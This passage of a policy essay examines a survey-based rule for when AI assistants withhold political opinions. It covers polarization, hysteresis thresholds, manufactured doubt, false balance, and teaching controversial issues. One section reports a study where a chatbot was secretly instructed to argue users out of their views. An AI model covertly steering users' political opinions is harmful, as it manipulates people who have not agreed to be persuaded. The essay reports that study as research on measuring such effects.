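- **Equality of size** is P₁ log₂(1/P₁) + P₂ log₂(1/P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the groups' shares of the population. It is 1 for two equal groups and about 0.72 for an 80–20 split.

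On this view, a society is most polarized when it consists of two cohesive groups of equal size that are far apart. In the United States, separation rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, while dispersion and equality of size hardly changed. Separation was roughly flat until 2008, rose steadily until 2020 and then fell slightly. The left-leaning group moved further left over the whole period, and the right-leaning group barely moved.

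K-means always produces two groups, even when opinions have no natural division, so a separation of 0.22 doesn't show that Americans formed two camps in 1988. The increase in separation is more informative, especially since Young and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans, and liberals and conservatives, grew further apart over the same years.

The groups moved apart on all 14 questions, which is the most important result for a rule about individual questions. On abortion, their average positions had been almost the same in 1988. If a developer had used gaps between groups to identify contested questions, it could have added many questions to its list of contested questions within a few years. Users might then have noticed the assistant becoming more reticent about politics in general.

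Contention did not necessarily rise as the gaps grew. On seven of the 14 questions, both groups moved in the same direction at different speeds. If support rises from 50% to 90% in one group and from 40% to 60% in another of equal size, the gap grows from 10 points to 30. But overall support rises from 45% to 75%, so contention falls from 0.99 to 0.75.

Opinion is more stable in some places. Teney and Rupieper (2023), in *A New Social Conflict on Globalisation-Related Issues in Germany?*, studied German opinion on immigration, the European Union, economic liberalism and the environment between 1989 and 2019. They found no consistent increase in polarization, either overall or between social groups, but how often Germans named immigration and the environment among the country's most important problems did change. People can start arguing more about a question without becoming more divided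 on it, so a developer shouldn't treat a surge of news coverage as evidence that a question has become contested.

### Old surveys in new models

An assistant can follow the rule perfectly and still rely on outdated opinion data. Suppose pollsters ask a question every 24 months and take 3 months to publish the results. The developer spends 3 months training and testing a model, which stays in use for 12 months. If training begins just before new results come out, the latest published data are already 27 months old. They are 30 months old when the model is released and 42 months old when the developer replaces it.

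Opinion can change a lot within a few years. Support for requiring the MMR vaccine for school fell by 12 points between Pew's 2019 and 2023 surveys, which were 41 months apart. With a threshold of 0.7, a model trained on the 2019 figures could still have been giving its opinion in early 2023, after the question had become contested.

Looking up survey results during the conversation removes the delays caused by training and use, but the developer still has to wait for a new survey. The developer can shorten that wait where it matters most by polling more often on questions near the threshold. Support for the MMR requirement fell by about 3.5 points a year. At that pace, an 80% majority would fall below a 77% threshold in under a year, while a 97% majority would take almost six. Polling on both questions every two years would be too infrequent for the first and more frequent than necessary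 for the second.

### Two thresholds

More frequent surveys can also make the assistant inconsistent. When opinion on a question is close to the threshold, small changes and sampling error can move the result back and forth across it. The assistant would then give an opinion one month, withhold it the next and then give it again, though hardly anyone had changed their mind.

The usual way to stop a question from repeatedly joining and leaving the list of contested questions is to set a higher threshold for joining than for leaving. Similarly, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the heating doesn't keep switching on and off at 20.

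Suppose a question joins the list when its contention rises above 0.5 (a majority below about 85%) and leaves only when its contention falls below 0.36 (a majority above 90%). The table shows one question over six surveys.

| Survey | Majority | Contention | With one threshold (0.5) | With two (0.5 and 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0.48 | Settled | Settled |
| 2 | 84% | 0.54 | Contested | Contested |
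| 3 | 87% | 0.45 | Settled | Contested |
| 4 | 84% | 0.54 | Contested | Contested |
| 5 | 88% | 0.42 | Settled | Contested |
| 6 | 91% | 0.33 | Settled | Settled |

With one threshold, the classification changes four times. With two, it changes twice.

The thresholds should be farther apart than two surveys are likely to differ by chance. If 85% of people agree and each survey interviews 1,000 people at random, two surveys will usually differ by no more than about 3 points, so the 5-point distance between 85% and 90% is enough. The same approach works for gaps between groups. If same-sex marriage had joined the list at a 30-point party gap and could leave only when the gap fell below 20 points, it would have stayed on the list in every poll in the table since 2015.

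The drawback is that two questions with 88% majorities could be classified differently because one used to be more divisive. This will look arbitrary to anyone who sees only the latest figures, so the developer should publish the earlier ones too. The developer must also decide how to classify a new question that falls between the thresholds. If giving an opinion on a divisive question is worse than withholding one unnecessarily, the developer should treat the new question as contested at first.

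### Creating division on purpose

So far, public opinion has changed for reasons unrelated to AI assistants. But if an assistant withholds its opinion whenever people are divided on a question, anyone who dislikes that opinion has an incentive to divide them.

Under the rule, opponents of a popular policy can stop the assistant from endorsing it by changing fewer people's minds than they would need to end its majority support. Suppose 88% of people support a policy and the assistant says that it does too. An industry that opposes the policy would have to change the minds of 38% of the population to bring support down to half. The industry would need to change the minds of only 3% to stop the endorsement, because a majority of 85% has a contention of 0.51, which is high enough for the assistant to withhold its opinion.

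Politicians may be able to create division just by taking a position. In an experiment published in 2019, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Donald Trump supported the liberal policy on an issue and others that he supported the conservative one, while a third group heard nothing about his views. Both statements were true, because Trump had at various times supported both liberal and conservative policies on the same issues, such as the minimum wage. Republicans were more likely to support a policy when they heard that Trump did, even if it was liberal. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found a similar pattern in surveys that interview the same people repeatedly. Voters often chose a politician first and adopted that politician's policies later.

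Voters don't always follow their party's leaders, though. In 2015, Gallup's *Record-High 60% of Americans Support Same-Sex Marriage* reported that Republican support had reached a new high of 37%, although none of the party's declared presidential candidates supported same-sex marriage. Republican support kept rising for several years while most of the party's leaders remained opposed. It later fell while conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes, but the timing doesn't show that the campaign caused the fall.

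Politicians are also entitled to persuade their supporters. If a party leader's speech divides the country over a policy, an assistant that endorses the policy really does contradict more people than before. The rule can't distinguish division that follows an honest argument from division that someone created to silence the assistant, and often people couldn't either.

The American tobacco industry ran the best-documented campaign to manufacture doubt. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, cigarette companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to fund research. In 1969, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product" and a means of "establishing a controversy". In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the major cigarette companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers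 of smoking.

A rule that sets aside questions of fact should resist this kind of campaign. It would never tell models to withhold an opinion on whether smoking causes cancer, however many people the industry had confused. But doubts about facts also affect opinions on policy. People who weren't sure that smoke was harmful had less reason to support a ban on smoking in restaurants, and the rule does use public opinion to classify policy questions like that one.

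The effect of such a campaign also depends on how the developer counts people who are unsure. Suppose 88% of people support a smoking ban and 12% oppose it, and a campaign then makes 20% of the population unsure, all of them former supporters. If the developer treats unsure people as conflicting with nobody, contention falls from 0.42 to 4 × 0.68 × 0.12 = 0.33, and the assistant keeps giving its opinion. If the developer counts everyone who doesn't support the ban as an opponent, contention rises to 4 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.87, and the campaign succeeds in making the assistant withhold its opinion. Counting unsure people separately is better protection here, though a campaign could still succeed by turning some of them into opponents.

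AI makes campaigns to change public opinion cheaper. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models persuaded people more effectively than standard campaign advertisements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, but someone running a campaign could choose a different model.

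A developer could require a question to stay above the threshold in several surveys over a year or more before it joins the list. This would keep a short burst of advertising from having any effect, but the list would also respond more slowly to genuine changes in opinion. The rule wouldn't have stopped the tobacco industry, whose campaign lasted for decades. Having staff review suspicious changes might catch more manipulation, but it would return the decision to the developer whenever its staff thought the public had been misled.

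How the assistant handles contested questions probably matters more. If it refused to discuss them, a campaign that divided the public enough would stop it from sharing the evidence as well as its opinion. If it instead gives a balanced answer with accurate facts, the campaign gains much less, because the assistant still tells users that smoke causes cancer even though it no longer says it supports the smoking ban.

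### Whether assistants change the opinions being measured

Assistants might also change public opinion. If an assistant gives its opinion on a settled question and persuades many of the people who disagree, the next survey will show more agreement. The assistant will then have helped produce the data that allow it to keep giving its opinion.

Assistants are persuasive enough that their effect on public opinion is worth checking. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI model or a person, and rate it again. The conversations typically took about 14 minutes. Across the first two studies, AI moved people about 14 points further towards its side than a control group that chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, including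 four world champions, moved them by about 8 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate.

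Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Everyone in that experiment had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for planning trips, looking up facts and other everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers divided them at random into three groups:

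- One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A second group used the normal chatbot.
- A third group also used the normal chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. That shift is within the margin of error, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

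The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings to bring it up. This rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations suggested more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions didn't move any further. A passing remark in an answer about personal finances seems to be much less persuasive than a whole conversation about basic income.

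The small effect suggests that an assistant won't change public opinion much through hints in unrelated conversations. But the rule governs what the assistant does when someone asks about the question directly, which is closer to the open conversation. The size of the feedback loop then depends on how many people ask.

A rough calculation suggests that it would usually be small. Suppose 86% of people hold the majority view on a question, the assistant agrees with them, and 5% of the population asks about it in a year. The assistant can win over only the 14% who disagree. If each of its conversations were as persuasive as the open one about basic income, the majority would grow by

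0.05 × 0.14 × 21 = 0.15 points

Even that is probably too high, because the open chatbot was instructed to persuade, unlike an assistant that briefly gives its opinion when asked. If the effect also faded as much as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, only about 0.02 points would remain some months later. If everyone asked the assistant for its opinion, the immediate effect would be about 3 points, which is enough to matter near a threshold.

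The loop can also run the other way if the assistant disagrees with the majority on a settled question, as the basic rule allows. The assistant could then persuade some of the 86%, and under the same assumptions opinion would immediately shift by about 0.9 points. That would raise contention from 0.48 to about 0.51 and put the question on the list. The assistant would stop giving its opinion, and the effect would fade. If there were only one threshold, the question would then drop off the list again. Two thresholds would prevent this switching, and letting the assistant give only opinions that a large majority shares would prevent this loop altogether.

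Effects in real use could be smaller or larger than in these calculations. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, so they expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. They also cite an analysis by Anthropic of conversations with Claude in the United States in September 2026, in which only about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. But effects could also be larger, because eight weeks is short compared with years of daily use. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of just changing its instructions.

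A company that covertly tried to shift opinion might be discovered. People who had used the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues also suggest that outside auditors could detect the change by giving a chatbot the same prompts over time. But a shift of one point could be enough to change how the rule classified a question close to the threshold.

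Balanced answers may affect opinion too. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that they made people more confident. The models in that study had instructions to strengthen or weaken people's views, so the results may not apply to an assistant that only presents both sides. If they do, more people might answer "don't know" in the next survey. That would lower contention, and the assistant could start giving its opinion because its balanced answers had made people unsure.

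Developers could measure these effects directly by randomly giving some users the assistant's opinion on a sample of questions and others a balanced answer, then surveying both groups several months later. They could multiply the difference between the groups by the share of the population that asks each question to estimate how much of a change in opinion the assistant could have caused. Testing the effect of balanced answers would also require a third group that received only facts.

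## Does public disagreement show that a question is open?

In a 2012 survey for the US National Science Foundation, 74% of Americans knew that the Earth goes around the Sun. If everyone else counts as disagreeing, contention is 0.77, which is higher than any threshold that YouGov's polls support. A rule based on disagreement alone would therefore stop an assistant from saying whether the Earth goes around the Sun.

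Stray and colleagues set aside questions of fact, which avoids treating a factual question as open just because many people get it wrong. But excluding only those questions needs a reason. If mistakes about astronomy don't make the answer uncertain, mistakes about morality or policy might not either, and a large minority could be wrong.

### The debate about teachers

Philosophers of education have argued for decades about whether public disagreement shows that a question is open, because teachers also have to decide when to argue for a conclusion and when to present the positions and let students decide. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) describes three of the main ways to make that choice.

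Under the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if many people disagree about it. The survey rule is a numerical version of this criterion. Under the epistemic criterion, which Robert Dearden proposed in 1981 and Michael Hand defended in 2008, a question is controversial only if people can hold opposing answers without being unreasonable. Under the political criterion, a moral question is controversial unless the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights, settle it.

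Suppose 30% of a country thinks that employers should be free to refuse to hire women. Contention is 0.84, so the question is controversial under the behavioural criterion. It isn't controversial under the political criterion, because the practice violates equal citizenship. Under the epistemic criterion, it is controversial only if the minority has a good argument, regardless of the minority's size.

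Dearden objected to the behavioural criterion because children argue about capital cities and spelling, which have known answers. Dearden also argued that treating every disputed question as open would teach students that truth is just whatever some group believes, with "epidemic relativism, and a sociological carnival as the result".

Hand thought neither objection was good enough. The capital city example is about how we use the word "controversial", not about how anyone should teach. As for relativism, Dearden hadn't shown that the behavioural criterion would cause it, or given a principle that explained why it would be bad. Hand supplied the principle, and the argument then runs as follows:

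1. Education should make people able and inclined to think rationally.
2. Thinking rationally means accepting a claim if the evidence and arguments for it are good enough, and not otherwise.
3. Teachers should therefore show students the evidence, help them assess it, and encourage them to accept the claims it adequately supports.
4. Many claims that people dispute have adequate support.
5. A teacher who presents one of these claims as open fails to encourage a belief that students have good reason to hold. Disagreement is therefore not enough to make a question one to teach as open.

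Hand also pointed out that the behavioural criterion misses some open questions. These have no settled answer, but hardly anyone argues about them because they are too remote from people's concerns.

The first step is the weakest when the argument is applied to an AI assistant. Education aims to develop students' reasoning, but an assistant might have other aims, such as keeping the trust of people who disagree with one another. Stray and colleagues make that aim central to their definition of neutrality. Someone who shares this aim can accept that one side of a dispute has the better argument and still want the assistant to withhold its opinion.

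That reply is much more convincing for some questions than for others. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism wants to know the answer, and an assistant that doesn't give it has failed at the task, even if it keeps everyone's trust. But if the question is whether abortion is wrong, the person may want help thinking it through, and a balanced answer can provide that.

### Public values

The political criterion is attractive because it would let a teacher, or an assistant, condemn slavery regardless of public opinion. Hand rejected it because liberal democracies separate public values from private ones to limit what the state may force people to do, and a teacher who endorses a moral view isn't forcing anyone to do anything. The same is true of an assistant.

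The result of applying the political criterion also changes when a society's values change. Anders and Shudak use the example of divorce, which people once condemned as a threat to the family and therefore to the stability of the state. It later became disputed, and is now widely accepted as a free choice between adults. A teacher following the criterion would have taught that divorce was wrong, then that the question was open, and then that divorce was acceptable.

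Developers of an assistant used around the world must also decide whose public values to apply. Many users don't live in liberal democracies, and those who do live under different constitutions. A short list of principles could still work as a backstop if it covers only matters like slavery and equal legal status. A longer list would start to settle questions, such as same-sex marriage, that the survey rule is meant to leave to users.

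Other philosophers accept the epistemic criterion but change its basis or scope. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) defends the criterion for "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments for it. *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (Tillson, 2023) argues that restricting the criterion to what politically reasonable citizens could accept either leads to absurd results or undermines itself. In *Revisited* (2025), Hand argues that a criticism called the "value worry" fails.

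### Replies to Hand

In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy argue instead that teachers should present an issue as open if it has traction in public life, for example on ballots, in courts, in party platforms or in legislatures. This differs from Hand's political criterion, which concerns a democracy's values rather than its current disputes.

Their test would avoid some of the survey rule's mistakes. No party campaigns on the claim that the Sun goes around the Earth, so that question would count as settled even though a quarter of people don't know the answer. But politicians do campaign against the view that humans are warming the planet, so counting that question as settled would also require looking at the evidence.

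Hess and McAvoy also discuss a teacher who presented torture as an open question when the Bush administration was defending harsh interrogations, and then steered the discussion. They conclude that the steering was wrong. An assistant would be wrong in the same way if it promised to present both sides of an issue and then made one sound foolish. Its users wouldn't know to be on guard, as they would if it had stated its opinion openly.

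In *The Case for Contention*, Jonathan Zimmerman and Emily Robertson classify disputes by who disagrees. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, they call a dispute maximally controversial when experts disagree, the public is emotionally invested in a lasting argument, and the issue is of public concern. In other disputes, such as those over evolution and global warming, experts disagree with a large part of the public. In still others, only experts disagree, and the public hardly notices.

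Anders and Shudak go further, arguing that a question is suitable for teaching as controversial if it matters in students' lives and experts dispute it. They object that Dearden and Hand expect students to judge the evidence for themselves, when people learn most of what they know by trusting those who know more. Their criterion applies a behavioural test to a smaller population, and it is useful here because a developer can survey experts too.

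It also has the old problem of deciding who the experts are. Anders and Shudak accept that people choose experts partly according to their own worldview. They suggest watching for experts who bring in an assumption only because it leads to the conclusion they want, but a program can't easily measure that.

### Germany's rule for teachers

Germany has had a working rule on this since 1976, when participants at a conference in Beutelsbach found some principles that conservative and left-wing educators could both accept after years of bitter conflict. Wehling (1977) recorded three in *Der Beutelsbacher Konsens im Wortlaut*. Teachers must not overwhelm students with the opinions they want them to hold. Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in class. Students must learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways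 to influence it.

The Beutelsbach Consensus doesn't require teachers to hide their opinions. Wehling thought a teacher's own view became fairly unimportant once students had heard the opposing views, and suggested that teachers might need to put special effort into presenting positions foreign to their students' backgrounds. Hummer, in *Wie weit geht das Kontroversitätsgebot und wie lässt es sich konkretisieren?*, calls the belief that the Consensus demands neutrality a common misunderstanding. Austria also uses the Consensus, and official guidance there allows teachers to give their own political judgment when the situation calls for it.

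An assistant could work this way too, by setting out each side's case and then saying which it finds stronger. But a teacher has perhaps 25 students, who will have other teachers with other opinions. An assistant may give the same opinion to millions of people, so it has more reason to stop after setting out the cases.

Hummer also complains that the Consensus gives no criteria for deciding what is controversial. Even its most important sentence is ambiguous, since "in scholarship and politics" could mean in both or in either. The Alternative for Germany, which won about a fifth of the vote in 2025, disputes the scientific consensus on climate change. German teachers would therefore have to present the cause of global warming as open if political controversy were enough, but not if scholars had to disagree as well.

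In practice, educators tend to separate the settled parts of a topic from the open ones. *Klimadidaktik und Beutelsbacher Konsens* (Schröder, 2025), a guide for teachers, describes a model teacher who tells the class that the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are not up for debate but that climate policies are. Students may still say whatever they think and can get good marks for arguing against a policy.

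Hummer reports that some German-speaking educators would put rationality first when it conflicts with showing controversy. Others are uneasy about letting science decide. They argue, citing Hannah Arendt, that politicians have always twisted and denied facts, so lessons that leave this out give a false picture of politics. An assistant can address that concern by reporting that a party denies a fact, and why, without treating the denial as a reason to doubt it.

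### Where the public and the experts part ways

The table sorts four real questions by whether the public and the experts are divided.

| | Experts divided | Experts united |
|---|---|---|
| Public divided | A $15 minimum wage: 62% of Americans in favour; 26% of economists expected substantially lower employment among low-wage workers and 24% did not | Humans as the main cause of global warming: 46% of Americans agreed; 4 of 3,000 scientific papers were sceptical |
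| Public united | Eating meat: about 5% of Americans are vegetarian or vegan; 48% of philosophers think eating meat is permissible and 45% think it is wrong | Whether the Holocaust happened: 3% of Americans call it a myth; historians do not dispute it |

The survey rule does well on the minimum wage and the Holocaust. On the minimum wage, a 2021 Pew survey of the public gives a contention of 0.94, so the assistant would withhold its opinion. The economists were on a University of Chicago panel surveyed in 2015, when another 38% were uncertain. Their question was narrower than the public's, since it was about jobs rather than whether the policy was a good idea, but their answers give no reason to think the matter is settled.

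A rule without an exclusion for facts would go badly wrong on global warming. In 2023, Pew found that 46% of Americans thought human activity was the main cause, 26% thought it was natural patterns, 14% saw no evidence of warming, and the rest were unsure. Even if unsure people conflict with nobody, contention is 4 × 0.46 × 0.40 = 0.74. Yet in a 2021 study, Mark Lynas and colleagues checked a random sample of 3,000 climate papers and found only four that were sceptical of human-caused warming.

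Genetically modified food is a similar case. In surveys that Pew published in 2015, 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought it was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. A rule that counted only the public's opinions would have kept the assistant from answering plainly.

On eating meat, by contrast, experts are more divided than the public. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Among the philosophers, 45% thought eating meat was wrong, including 18% who would also rule out other animal products, such as milk. Contention among them was about 0.86.

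The public figure comes from a 2023 Gallup poll about what people eat. Some people eat meat while believing it is wrong, so opinion is probably less united than behaviour. But if a survey found that 90% of people thought eating meat was acceptable, the rule would let an assistant agree with them and treat the question as settled, even though specialists who have studied the arguments are almost evenly split. Excluding questions of fact does not prevent this, because whether eating meat is wrong is a question of value.

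How serious that is depends on why the assistant withholds opinions. The rule has worked if the aim is to avoid contradicting large numbers of users, but it has failed if the aim is to avoid presenting an open question as closed, as we would expect from Hand's point about undisputed questions.

### What false balance does to beliefs

The mistake on global warming matters partly because balanced answers can do harm. Journalists have already tried this kind of balance on a large scale. For a 2004 study, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes explained it.

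Newspapers have since improved. A 2021 study by Lucy McAllister and colleagues examined 4,856 articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019 and found that about 90% represented the science accurately. It would be odd for an AI assistant to return to the older practice.

Experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016 show why the practice is a problem. Participants saw how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts largely agreed from those on which they didn't. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even though they could see the full count.

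This is worrying for assistants because a balanced answer often has the same form, with a paragraph for each side. Adding "most scientists accept the first view" may not fully undo the impression the two paragraphs create.

Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke found a similar effect for vaccines in 2013. People who read an article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines were safe, and more likely to think that experts were divided, than people who read only that there was no link. Megan Imundo and David Rapp later found that stating the weight of the evidence could reduce the effects of false balance on beliefs about climate change, though Koehler's results suggest that it is better to avoid creating the false impression in the first place.

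None of these experiments tested long-term use of an AI assistant, and most measured beliefs soon after people read a single article. But they all found effects in the same direction, and the errors concern what a user asking about a scientific dispute wants to know. Another reason for caution, from Schröder, is that people tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it repeated, even if a fact-check has challenged it.

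The same evidence is less damaging for questions of value. For example, reading two sides of the abortion debate may make people think, correctly, that others disagree about abortion.

### Can approval keep an assistant honest?

Stray and colleagues anticipate the objection that approval is not the same as truth. They respond mainly that they designed their method only for questions of value.

The researchers add that most current controversies mix facts with values. People disagree about which sources and methods deserve trust, and learning about a policy's consequences can change what they value. The researchers suspect that most disputes that look factual are really about how to choose and interpret sources.

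This is a good reason not to expect a clean division, but it doesn't make every factual dispute open. Someone may reject climate science because they deeply distrust universities. That distrust explains the belief and may deserve a respectful hearing, but it isn't evidence about global temperatures.

The more ambitious part of the defence is the claim that scrutiny from both sides would push developers towards accuracy. If an answer misleads people in favour of one side, the other side should notice and disapprove. The answer would then fall short of equal approval, and a developer looking for the answer that both sides approve of most would have a reason to reject it. To support this claim, Stray and colleagues cite research in which political motives helped people to check facts. They also expect sound arguments to persuade people better than weak ones placed beside them.

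This could fail. Suppose a plain answer about the cause of global warming scores 0.80 with people who accept the science and 0.35 with people who don't, while an answer that presents the science as uncertain scores 0.60 with both groups. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so both are on the Pareto frontier, and the misleading one wins because its scores are equal. The defence would work only if people who accept the science disliked the misleading answer so much that a more accurate one came closer to equal approval.

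Participants in the 2026 study complained more often of false balance when they disliked a balanced answer than when they disliked a model's default answer. But all the issues were questions of value, and some of those complaints may have come from people who simply thought the other side was wrong. Very low ratings were also rare for balanced answers, at 4%, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones.

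Stray and colleagues say they haven't tested either claim and leave both as "empirical questions for future work". A direct test would be to add a false statement to some otherwise balanced answers and measure whether approval falls, and on which side. Until someone runs that test, developers shouldn't rely on approval to detect factual errors.

Their method for choosing which sides to present would also cause trouble if anyone applied it to facts. They suggest choosing k positions so that any group with similar views and at least 1/k of the population is represented. They describe this as representing people rather than ideas, since a position needs only enough supporters to be included, whether or not it is plausible. With four positions, the cut-off is 25%, so the 26% of Americans who attribute warming to natural patterns could have their view included.

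The case for counting supporters is stronger for questions of value. Stray and colleagues argue that a view is no longer fringe once it has enough supporters to create a recognisable controversy, and that groups shut out of democratic debate are likely to turn against democracy. They make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence.

### Letting evidence remove questions

The obvious compromise is to put a question on a provisional list when survey disagreement about it passes the threshold, then have someone check whether the evidence settles any factual part of it. If so, the assistant answers that part plainly and withholds its opinion only on the rest.

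Suppose a user asks, "Should we tax carbon if the climate is changing naturally anyway?" The assistant should say that humans are the main cause of recent warming, then give the arguments for and against the tax. It would leave the user's mistake uncorrected if it treated the whole question as contested. It also shouldn't treat the whole question as factual, because it could then argue for a tax as if science had settled the matter.

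Dearden distinguishes several kinds of controversy, according to Anders and Shudak. Some exist because there isn't enough evidence. In others, people agree on what matters but weigh it differently, disagree about what matters, or start from different worldviews. Evidence can settle only the first kind. Economists may one day agree on how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, but people could still disagree about whether higher pay for most low-wage workers justifies losing those jobs.

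Unresolved factual questions need separate treatment. If the rule simply exempts all factual questions, it gives the assistant no reason to be careful with the unresolved ones. When a user asks whether a $15 minimum wage reduces employment, the assistant should say how strong the evidence is and where economists disagree, rather than pick a side just because the question is factual.

But someone must judge whether the evidence settles a question. If the company's staff do it, they regain some of the discretion that the survey rule removed. A company that wanted to take a side could call a question factual, declare the evidence settled and let its assistant argue for that side.

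Surveying experts seems to avoid this problem, but low contention doesn't always mean that experts agree. On the minimum wage, 26% of the economists agreed and 24% disagreed. If uncertain people are counted as conflicting with nobody, contention among the economists is only 4 × 0.26 × 0.24 = 0.25, which looks like agreement even though many of them didn't know. A question should therefore come off the list only when a very large share of experts endorse the same answer, not merely when few of them conflict.

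An expert majority should also not be enough to make an assistant stop withholding its opinion on a question of value. In the PhilPapers Survey, 82% of philosophers thought abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 13% thought it wasn't. Contention was 0.43, below a threshold of 0.5. If a majority of philosophers could settle moral questions, an assistant could tell Americans that abortion is permissible, although more than a third of them think it should be illegal in all or most cases.

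Hand would remove a moral question because the arguments on one side fail, which is a better reason. In 2007, Hand argued that teachers shouldn't treat the morality of homosexuality as controversial, because there was no good argument that it was wrong. Anders and Shudak applied the epistemic criterion to same-sex marriage and concluded that reasonable people could hold either view. The two questions aren't identical, but someone who accepts Hand's argument will probably think that Anders and Shudak are too generous to one side. A company using the criterion would have to decide who was right, and that decision would itself closely resemble an opinion.

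Official bodies can assess the evidence for questions of fact, but governments can change what those bodies say. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. Large studies, including a Danish one of more than 650,000 children, had found no link. A rule that relied only on that agency would then have treated the question as open. A safer rule would require several independent bodies in different countries to agree with each other and with the underlying studies.

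In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall, a political scientist who advises Meta, would leave more of the judgment with the companies. Hall thinks models should set out tradeoffs when evidence is mixed or values conflict, but "when the evidence is overwhelming, truth-seeking systems should say so". One of Hall's examples is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 wouldn't say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more.

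Hall admits that deciding when evidence is settled is "enormously difficult", and doesn't want experts to impose a single answer on every company. Hall would instead have companies document when their models stay neutral, when they assert facts and how they deal with uncertainty. Outsiders would check that the documentation was clear and accurate, but not whether the company was right about when to stay neutral and when to assert facts.

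Transparency alone would be too weak, since a company could openly treat vaccine safety as a matter of opinion. But it fits well with the combined rule. The company could publish every question that was selected using surveys and then removed because of the evidence, along with the factual claim, the sources and the names of the outside reviewers. Critics could then dispute a particular removal, as they can dispute a survey item.

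The harm from each kind of error also changes for questions of fact. In the earlier formula, an assistant withholds its opinion when the probability that a question is divisive exceeds W / (W + O). For facts, the relevant probability is that the evidence leaves the question open, and W now includes the harm of false balance. If withholding needlessly is four times as bad as speaking too soon, the assistant should withhold only when that probability is above 80%. This threshold seems reasonable for vaccine safety, where a vague answer can lead someone to skip a vaccination, but too high for a historical dispute where either error would do little harm.

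The combined rule returns some discretion to the company, but much less than it has now. Evidence can remove only factual claims, so the company couldn't use it to take a side on abortion, gun control or whether to have a carbon tax. The most likely abuse is to present a value judgment as a fact, for example by calling a policy "harmful" when the studies show only that it has disadvantages. Reviewers should therefore reject any claim that someone could dispute while accepting all the evidence.

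Whether to eat meat would still be left off the list, because public surveys would never show enough disagreement to include it. A developer could also add questions that divide experts, so that an even split among philosophers would be enough for the assistant to give both sides. Philosophers disagree about many questions that don't need a balanced answer, such as whether tables exist. But many people ask whether they should eat meat, and adding a question like that when experts are divided would do little harm, even though a majority of experts isn't enough to take a question off the list.

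## Could the rule fix the majority's view of an issue in place?

In 1958, the polling company Gallup first asked Americans whether they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and only 4% did. If everyone else counts as disapproving, contention was 0.15, below every threshold considered so far. A rule based on pooled disagreement would have classed the question as settled in the same year that police in Virginia arrested Richard and Mildred Loving, a mixed-race couple, for being married.

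### Marriage between Black and white Americans

The table combines figures from Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) and *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* (2011). The contention scores are additional calculations.

| Year | Approve | Contention | With a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 0.15 | Settled |
| 1968 | 20% | 0.64 | Contested |
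| 1997 | 64% | 0.92 | Contested |
| 2011 | 86% | 0.48 | Settled |
| 2021 | 94% | 0.23 | Settled |

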